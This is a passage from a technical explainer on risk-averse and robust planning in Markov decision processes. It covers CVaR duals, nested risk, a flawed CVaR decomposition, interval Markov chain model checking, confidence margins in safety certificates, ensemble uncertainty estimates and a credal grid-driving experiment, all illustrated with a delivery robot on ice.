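| 1,000 | 20.05% | 22% |

The middle column holds for any rewards. The trajectory in which the robot falls on every crossing determines it, because that trajectory's probability rises most when the slip chance increases. The last column is specific to this robot's rewards, which make CVaR a more cautious figure than the budget alone guarantees.

The values in both columns fall towards 20% because independent luck averages out. Over 1,000 crossings, the worst tenth of possible totals is not much worse than the average, but an error in the slip chance doesn't average out. CVaR at level 0.1 values 1,000 icy crossings at about 4,660, compared with 4,000 for the dry path, so the risk-averse robot takes the ice. If the true slip chance is 35%, it will collect 2,750 on average. EVaR at the same level is more cautious, but it too protects less as the number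 of crossings grows. It covers a constant slip chance of just over 50% for 10 crossings, 29% for 100 and 23% for 1,000.

The kernels that attain the worst case can also be physically unrealistic. Over ten crossings, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of every run with five or more falls and most of those with four. To produce that distribution, a fall on the tenth crossing must be certain if the robot has already fallen three times, but must keep its ordinary 20% chance if the robot has fallen five times. Chow and colleagues let their factors depend only on the time step and the states before and after it. Grand-Clément points out that the transition probabilities must in general depend on the whole history, so the equality needs either history-dependent factors or a state that records the falls so far.

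Because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, an outcome with probability zero in the nominal model stays at zero, however small α is. The other two duals have the same property, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if q gives any probability to an outcome that has none under p. In the robot's model, the dry path always leads to the door, so all these measures value that path at 4, even if the real path floods every spring. An outcome that is very rare in the model still gets little weight. At level 0.1, a one-in-a-million failure counts as at most a one-in-100,000 failure.

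### Caution at every step

A planner can renew the budget at every step by applying the risk measure ρ at each step instead of once to the total return. Applying it once is called static risk, and applying it at every step is called nested risk. For two steps with rewards r₁ and r₂, the nested value is ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂)), where the inner ρ is computed from the state reached after the first step.

This form does match an ordinary robust MDP. Start at the last step and replace CVaR by its dual, which gives a minimum over distributions p for the next state. The result is one number for each state. Go back a step, add the reward, and take another minimum. Repeating this gives

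v(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)],

U(s, a) = {p : 0 ≤ p(s′) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/α},

where P is the nominal kernel and each p sums to 1. Each minimum is taken separately, so the choice of p in one state places no restriction on the choice in another. The uncertainty set is therefore rectangular. Osogami proved an equivalence of this kind for nested risk measures built from certain coherent ones. (A coherent risk measure satisfies a few standard axioms, among them that doubling every return doubles the value. CVaR and EVaR are coherent, but the entropic risk measure isn't.)

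Chow and colleagues call nested risk very conservative, and the robot example shows why. At level 0.1, nested CVaR allows a 20% slip chance to rise to 100% at every crossing, so it values ten icy crossings at −70, the return from ten falls in a row. Static CVaR at the same level values them at 14, and the expected return is 50.

Nested risk can also give two different values to the same distribution of returns. Suppose two robots cross the ice at the same time, or one robot crosses it twice. Either way, the total is 16 with probability 64%, 1 with probability 32% and −14 with probability 4%. Static CVaR at level 0.2 is −2 in both cases. Nested CVaR is also −2 for the simultaneous crossings, because both results are determined in one step. For the successive crossings it is −14, because it is calculated as if the robot falls both times. Grand-Clément notes that this dependence on timing is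 one of the main drawbacks of nested risk.

The entropic risk measure avoids this problem. With λ = 0.1, it values the pair of crossings at 5.4 whether they happen together or in turn. According to Grand-Clément, it is the only risk measure, under fairly general assumptions, that can be computed backwards step by step and still depends only on the distribution of the total. If the measure must also be coherent, only the mean and the worst possible outcome qualify. Benyamine and colleagues prove a similar result for risk measures applied to uncertainty about the kernel. If such a measure depends only on the distribution of expected returns and is monotone, meaning that better returns never lower its value, only the worst case, the best case and the average are compatible with dynamic programming.

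### One budget for bad models and bad luck

The results so far start from a single nominal kernel. Rigter and colleagues start from a prior over kernels and apply CVaR to the total return in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, so that the measure responds both to ignorance and to chance. Their Proposition 1 describes the corresponding opponent. This opponent can multiply the prior probability of each kernel P by a factor δ(P), and can multiply the transition probabilities within that kernel by factors ξ_P. For a fixed policy, CVaR at level α equals the lowest expected return the opponent can achieve subject to

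δ(P) · ξ_P(s₀, a₀, s₁) · … · ξ_P(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, s_T) ≤ 1/α

for every kernel and every trajectory. (As before, the factors within each kernel may need to depend on the history.) If the opponent makes a bad kernel five times as likely at level 0.1, it can make any trajectory within that kernel only twice as likely.

The advantage of this approach appears when the robot commits to ten icy crossings. In each row of the next table, the average slip chance is 20% and the expected total is 50.

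| Why the robot slips | CVaR of the total return, level 0.1 | CVaR over kernels only, level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts, with a known 20% chance | 14 | 50 |
| A fixed chance of 5% or 35%, equally likely | −4.5 | 27.5 |
| Wheels that always slip (20% likely) or always grip | −70 | −70 |

The last column averages over luck within each kernel and applies CVaR only to uncertainty about the kernel, so it does not reflect the risk from gusts. CVaR of the total return includes both kinds of risk. It decreases as uncertainty about the kernel grows, because an unknown but fixed slip chance makes the falls occur together. Engineers who replace the prior with its average, a single kernel with a 20% slip chance, will get 14 in every row.

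However, one number can't show how much of the caution is due to each source. For example, a single crossing with a slip chance of 5% or 35% has a value of 2 under CVaR at level 0.5, the same as for gusts alone. The opponent can reach this value by leaving the prior at 50–50 and doubling both slip chances, to 10% and 70%, or by shifting the prior to 75–25 in favour of the slippery kernel and raising the slip chances to 20% and about 47%. Both choices respect the budget and give a 40% chance of a fall. The engineers would want to know which problem they have, because measuring the friction would help only with the ignorance.

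The proposition also depends on the prior. A kernel that the engineers gave zero probability keeps zero probability, and the opponent can imitate it only by using the same limited budget to make unlucky transitions more likely under the kernels they did include.

### An error about who moves first

The CVaR equalities concern the value of a given policy. Finding the best policy is harder, and a widely used method turned out to be wrong.

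The method starts from a formula that is correct for a fixed policy. The formula splits CVaR at level α over the possible next states. An opponent reweights those states by factors ξ(s′), and the risk level for the rest of the trajectory becomes α · ξ(s′). Chow and colleagues added the current risk level to the state and let the agent choose the best action for each combination of state and level. They stated that this gives the optimal policy for every initial risk level at once. Many later papers built on the method.

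*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted the claim that the dynamic programming decomposition of CVaR gives the optimal value. In its example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first it can take a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or decline and get 0. In the second it gets 10. The goal is to maximise CVaR at level 0.5, which is the average of the worst half of outcomes. That average is −14 if the agent gambles and 0 if it declines, so the best possible value is 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

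The mistake is that the method's equation reverses the order of moves. A real policy fixes the action in the first state, and the opponent then picks the worst weights for that policy. In the equation, the opponent picks the weights first and the agent responds. If the opponent puts all the weight on the first state, which is the worst case for declining, the agent gambles and gets 40. If the opponent puts 40% of the weight there, which is the worst case for gambling, the agent declines and gets 6. The opponent does best with a weight of 60%, which gives the agent 4. A real agent in the first state has no weights to respond to, because the opponent is imaginary.

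A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, prove that the method's value for a policy is never lower than the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They trace the error to policies whose actions depend on the risk level. A policy's true worst case may require a high risk level in some state, combined with an action that the policy takes there only at low levels. They also show that some problems have no single policy that is optimal for all initial risk levels. In a three-action version of the example, the best policies for initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same current level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there.

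Hau and colleagues list Rigter and colleagues' planning algorithm among those affected, along with work on motion planning for automated vehicles. Proposition 1 still holds because it evaluates a fixed policy. The problem was worse for EVaR, because a decomposition published in 2022 overestimated even the value of fixed policies. Hau and colleagues corrected the decomposition for evaluating fixed policies, but it still fails when used to choose a policy.

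A sound alternative for CVaR already existed. It uses another formula for the same quantity,

CVaR_α(G) = max_z { z − (1/α) E[max(z − G, 0)] }.

For a fixed threshold z, the planner minimises the average shortfall below z. This is an ordinary expected-value problem once the state includes the total reward so far. The planner then searches for the best z. Choosing the policy and choosing z are both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter. The method has two limitations. It adds a continuous state variable with no natural bounds, and it solves for only one risk level at a time. Godbout and Durand recommend accepting the second limitation and training a policy for the specific risk level one cares about.

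### What a risk-averse value guarantees

If a policy has a CVaR of v at level α under the nominal model, its expected return is at least v under any kernel that makes no trajectory more than 1/α times as likely as the nominal model does. An engineer can check whether a particular model error meets this condition. For example, a constant slip chance of 35% instead of 20% makes ten falls in a row 1.75¹⁰, or about 270, times as likely, so the guarantee covers this error only if α is below 0.4%. For a hundred crossings, the factor is about 2 × 10²⁴.

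CVaR is also an overly conservative way to get this protection. At the level that covers a 35% slip chance over ten crossings, it gives the icy path a value of about −14, because that level also covers many stranger kernels. Worst-case planning over an uncertainty set of slip chances from 20% to 35% gives the path a value of 27.5. Engineers who are worried about a specific error in the model should put that error in the uncertainty set.

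A risk-averse policy can't be called robust without stating the set of kernels it is robust to, and the inference fails most clearly against a real opponent. Someone who pushes the robot over on all ten icy crossings causes an outcome with a nominal probability of about one in ten million, which CVaR at level 0.1 raises to one in a million. Making α smaller doesn't solve the problem. As α approaches zero, the robot considers only the worst outcome its model allows, so it always takes the dry path, which is perfectly safe under that model. A person who notices this will wait there. The most risk-averse robot also rejects a coin toss between the paths, which would limit the damage, because under the nominal model it only adds a chance of falling on the ice.

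## What a formal verification result guarantees

A formal verification result comes with an explicit set of kernels, unlike a bare claim that a policy is robust. A certificate for the delivery robot might read, "With 99% confidence, the robot completes a 20-step route without crashing with probability at least 0.28." A computer has checked the 0.28 bound against every run and every kernel in the model. The certificate's meaning for a real robot depends on where the model's probabilities came from and whether they stay fixed.

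### From a model to a probability

A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes an MDP and a property, and computes the probability that a run satisfies the property. Two well-known examples are PRISM and Storm. Many properties concern reachability, such as "the robot eventually reaches the door", or reaching a goal without entering a bad state first. Engineers often write such properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, the formula

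P≥0.9 (¬crash U door)

means that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches the door and doesn't crash before then. The U stands for "until", and a crash, unlike the falls in earlier examples, ends the run.

Once a policy has settled the robot's actions, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. The model checker finds the probability of success x(s) from each state s by solving linear equations. It sets x(s) to 1 at the door and to 0 wherever the robot has crashed or can no longer reach the door. For every other state,

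x(s) = Σ_{s′} P(s, s′) x(s′).

If each of 20 steps carries a 1% chance of a crash, the probability of finishing without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. This calculation covers all possible runs, including those too rare to turn up in a simulation. But the result depends on the 1% figure, which engineers usually have to estimate.

An interval Markov chain replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound, and an interval MDP does the same for each action. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes how a tool finds the worst case. Suppose an action leads to the door with probability 0.5 to 0.8, to a detour with probability 0.1 to 0.4, and to a crash with probability 0.05 to 0.2. From the detour, the robot succeeds with probability 0.7. The tool first gives each outcome its lower bound,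 which leaves 0.35 to distribute. It raises the worst outcome, the crash, to its limit of 0.2, then gives the remaining 0.2 to the detour, which ends up at 0.3. The door stays at 0.5, so the worst-case probability of success is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71. The tool does this for every state and action, keeps the best action in each state, and repeats until the values settle.

### Two readings of one interval

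A slip chance "between 5% and 35%" can mean two different things, and Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, defined both. On the fixed reading, the environment picks one Markov chain from within the intervals at the start, and that chain governs the whole run. On the adversarial reading, the environment picks a new distribution from within the intervals at every visit to a state, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. (Sen and colleagues call the two models "uncertain Markov chains" and "interval Markov decision processes", but many researchers now use the second name for any MDP with intervals.)

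In a longer version of the paper, Sen and colleagues illustrate the readings with an internet router that drops packets when its buffer is full. The chance that the router sends a packet in a given microsecond depends on its security settings, and the manufacturer promises only that it is between 0.5 and 0.7. The settings don't change during a run, so the fixed reading applies. The chance that a new packet arrives varies with internet traffic, say between 0.3 and 0.7, so the adversarial reading applies. Sen and colleagues recommend the fixed reading for confidence intervals from sampling, where there is one true probability.

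### Where the readings agree

The lowest and highest probabilities of reaching a goal are the same whether the transition probabilities stay fixed or an adversary chooses them anew at each visit to a state. *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains* (Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska, 2013) gives a short proof. Every fixed chain is also an adversary strategy that chooses the same distribution at every visit, so the adversarial minimum can't be higher than the fixed one. It can't be lower either, because an adversary minimizing this probability gains nothing from memory. One of its best strategies therefore uses a single distribution for each state, which makes it one of the fixed chains. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to intervals whose endpoints contain unknown parameters.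 Garud Iyengar proved a counterpart for expected rewards in 2005.

A model checker can treat a fixed but unknown crash probability as if an opponent chose it at every step and still compute reachability exactly. For more complex properties, assuming an opponent makes the computation much easier than assuming a fixed value.

| Property | Fixed reading | Adversarial reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P-complete | P-complete |
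| Any PCTL formula | In PSPACE, but NP-hard, coNP-hard and Square-Root-Sum-hard | P-complete |

A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model, and P-complete problems are the hardest of these. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, though the running time may be exponential. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The Square-Root-Sum problem is to decide whether a sum of square roots is below a given bound. When Chen and colleagues wrote, it had been an open question since 1976 whether this problem is even in NP.

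Sen and colleagues proved that model checking is in PSPACE under both readings, and is NP-hard and coNP-hard under the fixed one. *Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains* (Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger, 2008) then lowered the bound for the adversarial reading to coNP, even for a richer logic that can also express what must happen infinitely often. The remaining obstacle was the number of extreme distributions the adversary can choose from. By Sen and colleagues' count, a state with 20 possible successors can have up to about ten million. Chen and colleagues avoided listing them by using the ellipsoid method, which can solve a linear program given only a fast test for finding a violated constraint.

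The fixed reading is harder, even though it gives the environment less freedom, because an unknown transition probability must have the same value everywhere it appears in a formula. The equations therefore multiply unknown quantities together. Under the adversarial reading, the tool can find each worst case separately.

### Where they differ

The readings can give different answers when a property contains two claims about probability. Suppose a patch of ice sends the robot left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise right. Every fixed chain satisfies the property "left has probability at least 0.5, or right has probability at least 0.5", because the two probabilities add up to 1. The property fails on the adversarial reading because the model checker tests each claim against its own worst case, and either direction can have a probability as low as 0.4.

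The readings can also give different results for a property that depends on the history of a run, even if the property makes only one claim about probability. Suppose the robot crosses the ice twice, with a slip chance p between 5% and 35%. If p is fixed across both crossings, the probability of exactly one fall is 2p(1 − p), which lies between 9.5% and 45.5%. An adversary that sees the first crossing before setting the slip chance for the second can lower this probability to 8% or raise it to 56%.

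A tool may switch to the adversarial reading without the user noticing. To check a property about history, model checkers add a record of the relevant events to the state, which Suilen and colleagues describe as a product construction. The icy crossing then appears as several states, one for each possible history, and a standard algorithm for interval MDPs can choose a different slip chance in each. The resulting bound of 56% is correct but loose if the true slip chance is fixed. The opposite mistake is worse, because a bound of 45.5% calculated for a fixed slip chance can fail when the ice changes between crossings.

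Even for reachability, the agreement depends on the intervals including their endpoints. Sproston's *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* gives an example that amounts to a robot pushing at a stiff gate. Each push opens the gate with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If that probability is fixed, however small, the gate eventually opens with probability 1. But an adversary can set it to 1/2 for the first push, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. The gate then opens with a probability of only about 0.71, even if the robot pushes forever. A positive lower limit on the probability per push, such as 1%, would rule this out.

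### A choice between known environments

Engineers sometimes know that the robot faces one of a few specific situations. They can model this as a multi-environment MDP, a finite set of MDPs that share states, actions and rewards but have different transition kernels. For example, suppose one of two buttons opens the customer's door, and nobody knows which. A robot that presses the left button and then, if the door stays shut, the right one is certain to get in.

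Replacing the two environments with intervals removes this guarantee. Each button's chance of opening the door would range from 0 to 1, which also allows a kernel in which neither button works, so the worst-case probability of success drops from 1 to 0. An engineer who sees the 0 might conclude that the robot needs a better policy, even though the 0 results from the choice of intervals.

Keeping the environments separate makes the problem harder to solve. Suilen and colleagues explain that the uncertainty set is no longer rectangular and the best policy may need both memory and random choices. Treating the environment as a hidden part of the state turns the problem into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), but methods designed for this special case can do better than general POMDP methods. Deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete,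 while the corresponding question for general POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete and so can require exponential time.

### Hidden states and the rules of the game

A robust POMDP has hidden states and an uncertainty set of transition probabilities. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) treat it as a game between the agent and an opponent, "nature", who picks the transition probabilities. They prove that the game's value can depend on how long nature's choices last and on who moves first. They also report that existing algorithms make different assumptions about how long the choices last, often without stating them.

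Their example of lasting choices is a delivery drone. If a dented blade makes the drone drift, the drift probability is unknown but fixed, so nature must choose it once and keep it. Wind changes over time, so nature may choose again at every step. In one intermediate case, a city might move its monitors around while deciding how to police a no-fly zone, then leave them in place, which fixes the drone's chance of detection from that point on.

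In many fully observable problems, nature gains nothing by changing its choices over time. But when some states are hidden, the agent generally needs to remember what it has observed, and nature can exploit this by changing its choices. In one small problem from Bovy and colleagues, the agent can secure 66⅔ if nature's choices are fixed, but only 65½ if they can change. The difference is small, but it means that a certificate that assumes fixed conditions, such as a dented blade, can be invalid when conditions change, as wind does.

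The order of moves can matter far more. In another of their examples, a single probability p, between 0.1 and 0.9, affects both of the agent's actions, and any change in p that helps one action hurts the other. If nature sees the agent's action first, it sets p to 0.1 against one action and 0.9 against the other, and the agent gets 30. If nature must choose first, its best choice is p = 0.5, and the agent gets 150 by picking an action at random. This problem has no hidden states, so the order of moves can affect ordinary robust MDPs too. The values of two policies are not comparable if they come from tools that assume different orders.

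### Learning the intervals

Engineers can get intervals by counting. If the robot crashed on k of n visits to an icy step, the estimated crash chance is p̂ = k/n. Suppose the visits were independent and all had the same true crash chance p. By Hoeffding's inequality,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 1,000 visits and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the margin is about 0.051. If the robot crashed 10 times, its estimated crash chance is 0.01 and its estimated probability of surviving 20 such steps is 0.82. But the interval extends to a crash chance of about 0.061, which would reduce the survival probability to 0.28. The next table shows how the guarantee improves with more data if the estimated crash chance stays at 0.01.

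| Visits | Margin | Highest crash chance per step | Guaranteed survival over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 6.1% | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 2.6% | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 1.5% | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.2% | 0.79 |

If the true crash chance is 1%, nearly one route in five will end in a crash, so collecting more data can bring the guarantee closer to 0.82 but never past it. Only a safer policy or better hardware can lower the crash rate.

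A guarantee can also be weak because the formula behind it is loose. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for rare and common events, although the frequency of a rare event varies less. An exact binomial interval for 10 crashes in 1,000 visits has an upper limit of only about 2.1%, which guarantees a survival probability of 0.65 from the same data.

The calculation above assumes that all 20 steps share one crash chance. Suppose instead that each step has its own, and the robot has visited each step 1,000 times. To be 99% confident that all 20 intervals are correct, the engineers can give each an error probability of 0.05%. The margin then widens to 0.064, and if every estimate is 1%, the guarantee falls to 0.21. If the engineers can assume that the ice is the same everywhere, they can pool all 20,000 visits, which raises the guarantee to 0.65.

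Two recent papers exploit structure of this kind. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses parameters that several transitions share, which in its experiments consistently produced better policies and stronger guarantees from the same data at the same confidence level. For states made up of several variables, *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) learns an uncertainty set for each variable's transitions instead of one for the whole state, which reduces the data needed. But the extra guarantee depends on the assumed structure being correct. If some steps are slicker than others, a route that keeps returning to the slickest ones could do worse than the pooled guarantee.

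Hoeffding's margin also assumes that the engineers chose the number of visits in advance. If they recalculate after every visit and stop as soon as the certificate looks good enough, their real confidence is below 99%. One remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, are all correct simultaneously. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies this method to model checking.

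*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that, in a general unknown MDP, samples alone can't certify that an agent reaches its goal with probability 1. A trap that catches the agent once in a billion steps would almost certainly not appear in a million samples. Certification becomes possible if the engineers know a minimum value for all nonzero transition probabilities. If that minimum is 1% and a transition hasn't occurred in 459 tries, they can be 99% confident that it doesn't exist.

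### Three numbers in a certificate

The certificate based on 1,000 visits involves three numbers that are easy to confuse.

| Number | What it measures | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | The probability of surviving the route if the crash chance is exactly 1% | A different policy or safer hardware |
| 99% | How often the method produces an interval that contains the true crash chance | The engineers' choice of δ |
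| 0.28 | The probability of surviving the route at the worst crash chance in the interval | All of the above, more data or a tighter formula |

The 99% is the confidence that the guarantee holds, not the robot's chance of survival. Engineers can raise it as high as they like by accepting a weaker guarantee. With the same 1,000 visits, raising the confidence to 99.9999% lowers the guaranteed probability of survival to 0.14. A company that advertised only the higher confidence level would make the robot sound safer, even though the guaranteed probability of survival had fallen.

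The 99% refers to how often the method works: if many teams each collected their own data, at least 99% of them would get an interval containing the true crash probability. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. An engineer would need a prior to calculate that.

A percentage in a certificate can also be the share of conditions under which the guarantee holds. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone whose chance of crashing depends on the weather, where past records show how often each kind of weather occurs. A tool can use these records to search for a guarantee that holds on a given share of days. Suppose the drone survives with probability 0.99 on the calmest 90% of days and 0.5 on the rest. A certificate could correctly guarantee a survival probability of 0.99 on 90% of days, although the average over all days is 0.94 and the worst case is 0.5.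 Because the 90% describes the weather, more data would make it more accurate but not necessarily higher.

A certificate that assumes a drone can observe the weather before choosing its policy doesn't apply to a drone that must use the same policy every day.

### When the true kernel is outside the set

Because the two readings agree for reachability, the guarantee of 0.28 holds even if changes in the ice make the crash chance vary from step to step, as long as it never exceeds 6.1%. But the engineers measured the crash chance during one period, so they can't tell from the data whether it will stay within that limit. If a thaw later raises it to 8%, the probability of survival falls to 0.19.

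More data can make a certificate more vulnerable to drift. Suppose the crash chance rises from 1% to 3% after the engineers have finished sampling, which lowers the probability of survival to 0.54. The certificate from 1,000 visits still holds because it guaranteed a probability of at least 0.28. The certificate from 100,000 visits guaranteed at least 0.74, so it is now false. The extra visits narrowed the interval around the old crash chance so much that it excludes the new one. Engineers who expect drift should widen the interval by the expected amount, in addition to the sampling margin.

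If the samples come from a simulator, the certificate applies only to the simulator. For example, a certificate based on a million simulated steps, with a 1% crash chance, guarantees a survival probability of 0.79 in the simulator. If the real crash chance is 5%, the real survival probability is 0.36.

The guarantee covers an opponent only if nothing the opponent can do moves the transition probabilities outside the intervals. An opponent who could choose the crash probability at every step, knowing everything the robot had done, still couldn't push the probability of survival below 0.28 without raising the crash probability above 6.1%. But an opponent who can knock the robot over can raise the crash probability to 1, which reduces the probability of survival to 0. Data from days when nobody interfered don't help, because they only narrow the interval around the probability of an accidental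 crash.

To get a guarantee against an opponent, engineers have to include the opponent's possible actions in the model, which makes it a stochastic game. Badings and colleagues point to PRISM-games, a version of PRISM that can check such games. The guarantee then covers every strategy made up of those actions, but not actions the engineers left out.

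## Experiments that separate random outcomes from unknown dynamics

The intervals in a certificate come from counting what happened in each state. A robot that sees through a camera may never encounter the same state twice, so its engineers usually train neural networks to predict what will happen. The most common way to tell randomness from ignorance is then to train several networks and compare their predictions.

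### Spread and disagreement

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method for an ensemble of K networks. Network k predicts an average outcome μₖ and a spread σₖ around it. The average spread is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the variation that remains if a network's prediction is right. The variance of the K averages is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because networks trained on plenty of data should agree. With each spread squared to give a variance, the two parts add up:

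total variance = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the mean of the μₖ.

To apply this to the delivery robot, we count a fall as 1 and a clean crossing as 0. A network that estimates the slip chance as p then predicts an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The overall chance of a fall is 20% in each row of the table.

| Why the robot slips | What the networks predict | Average variance within a network | Variance between networks |
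|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts | All predict 20% | 0.16 | 0 |
| A fixed chance of 5% or 35% | Half predict 5%, half 35% | 0.1375 | 0.0225 |
| Wheels that always slip or always grip | One in five predicts 100%, the rest 0% | 0 | 0.16 |

The total is 0.16 every time, but a well-behaved ensemble can tell the three cases apart.

The networks can agree even when the dynamics are unknown, as Young proved. If every network predicts 5% and the true figure is 35%, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is still zero. This can easily happen because the networks usually share training data and architecture, and often a simulator.

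Disagreement can also fail to shrink when it should. Charpentier and colleagues found no proof that an ensemble's disagreement falls as data accumulate, and no guarantee that a finite ensemble gives meaningful estimates for extreme inputs. Dropout needs less computation and gets many predictions from one network by switching off random units, but its estimates provably do not narrow with more data.

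Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, studied what happens in a noisy environment when an algorithm penalises disagreement between its critics, the networks that estimate the return an action will lead to. Many algorithms train several critics and, as a precaution, use the lowest estimate, which equals the average minus a deduction that depends on how much the critics disagree. An error shared by all the critics doesn't change the deduction, so the precaution doesn't correct it.

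The deduction can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues trained ten critics on a simulated bus line with random passenger arrivals and travel speeds. With the lowest estimate as the training target, the critics undervalued actions by an average of 673. With the mean estimate, they overvalued them by 16, and the total reward on fresh test days rose by about 33,000. The improvement appeared in all three training runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that taking the minimum caused underestimation on this bus line, but say that their results don't identify which part of the uncertainty was aleatoric and which epistemic. Their full method also included a bonus based on the size of the network weights, originally meant as a proxy for sensitivity to noise. In every run, the full method did worse than the same method without the bonus.

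### A short cut through cells seen k times

An experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, October 2026) avoids most of these problems by using a world small enough to enumerate. It varies how much an agent knows about a danger while keeping the danger the same.

A simulated car must reach a target on a grid of 11 by 13 cells. The reward is −1 for each step, 40 for reaching the target and −8 for a crash, which ends the drive. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.1, so the car crashes on about 27% of drives (1 − 0.9³). The short route still has an average return of 20.4, while a safe detour of 26 steps always has a return of 14. The worst tenth of drives on the short route are all crashes, with an average return of about −12.

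Löhr and colleagues compared three agents that plan from a fixed dataset and can't explore. The dataset has 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell but only k of each hazard cell, where k ranges from 1 to 50.

| Agent | Crash probabilities it considers | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The observed crash rate in each cell | Expected return |
| Point estimate with CVaR | The observed crash rate in each cell | CVaR at level 0.1 |
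| Plausible set with CVaR | Every plausible crash rate in each cell | A bound on the worst CVaR at level 0.1 |

A crash rate counts as plausible if it makes the observations at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting rate does. With plenty of data, the range of plausible rates is approximately a 95% confidence interval. After k observations without a crash, the best-fitting rate is 0 and the highest plausible rate is 1 − 0.15^(1/k), which is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

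For each value of k, Löhr and colleagues drew 150 datasets and drove each agent's planned route 1,000 times. The agent that maximised expected return crashed on about 27% of drives and had an average return of 19.1. The agent with the plausible set never crashed at any k. The agent that applied CVaR to the point estimate drove into the hazard when k was small but avoided it when k was large.

That last agent is as risk-averse as the safe one, but if its data contain no crash, the estimated crash rate is zero, and CVaR can't raise a probability of zero. With one observation per cell, 73% of datasets contain no crash in a given set of three hazard cells. This falls to 8% with eight observations per cell and about 0.2% with twenty.

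On a larger map, the same agent needed far more data. The map has 329 hazard cells in a belt twelve rows deep, each with a crash probability of 1.2%, and the short cut crashes on 13.5% of drives. The agent took the short cut at every k up to 67, still crossed the hazard in 73% of datasets at k = 90, and was safe only from k = 167. Selection probably explains part of this. After 90 observations each, about a third of hazard cells have no recorded crashes, or about nine in an average row of 27. A planner searching for the best route will find a path through such cells if one exists. The agent with the plausible set took the detour from the first observation on.

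### One parameter for ignorance, another for risk

Löhr and colleagues' rule has two parameters. The threshold α sets how well a crash rate must fit the data to count as plausible, and τ is the CVaR level. The driving test used α = 15% and τ = 0.1.

| | τ = 1 (no aversion to randomness) | τ below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (best-fitting model only) | Expected return under the point estimate | CVaR under the point estimate |
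| α below 1 | Worst expected return over the plausible models | CVaR guarded against every plausible model |

The effect of α fades as data accumulate, because the plausible set shrinks, while the effect of τ stays. The driving test covers only three of the four combinations, omitting α below 1 with τ = 1, which is an ordinary robust MDP. The published rewards imply that this planner would take the detour after eight clean observations of each hazard cell, when the plausible crash rate goes up to 21%. After twenty, the upper limit falls to 9%, and the planner would take the short route because it has the higher expected return. Running this fourth agent would have shown directly that a set of plausible models, without risk aversion, doesn't keep the car out of a well-measured danger.

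The plausible set also sometimes excludes the true rate. After twenty clean observations, its upper limit is 9%, but the true rate is 10%. The agent still takes the detour because three cells at 9% give a 25% chance of a crash, so crashes fill the worst tenth of outcomes. The perfect safety record therefore depends on both parameters, and in some datasets τ compensates for a set that excludes the true rate.

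The cautious agent avoids the hazard only if it also knows the detour well. With 1,000 clean observations per cell, the highest plausible chance of a crash somewhere on the detour is 4.6%. With only 100, it would be about 38%, and the worst tenth of drives would then all be crashes on either route. Because crashes late on the detour come after more steps and give a lower return, the cautious agent would choose the short cut through the hazard.

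The test supports the claim that the rule protects a planner from a fixed danger that the dataset barely covers, provided the dataset covers the alternative well. It doesn't show how much return the agent loses by following the rule when the suspected danger is harmless. If the hazard cells never caused a crash, the short route would return 32 instead of the detour's 14. Yet even after 50 crash-free observations of each cell, the worst plausible crash rate over three cells would be 10.8%, and the agent would still take the detour. The test also didn't include an opponent who could move the hazard after seeing the car's route.

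### Betting and traffic under a known prior

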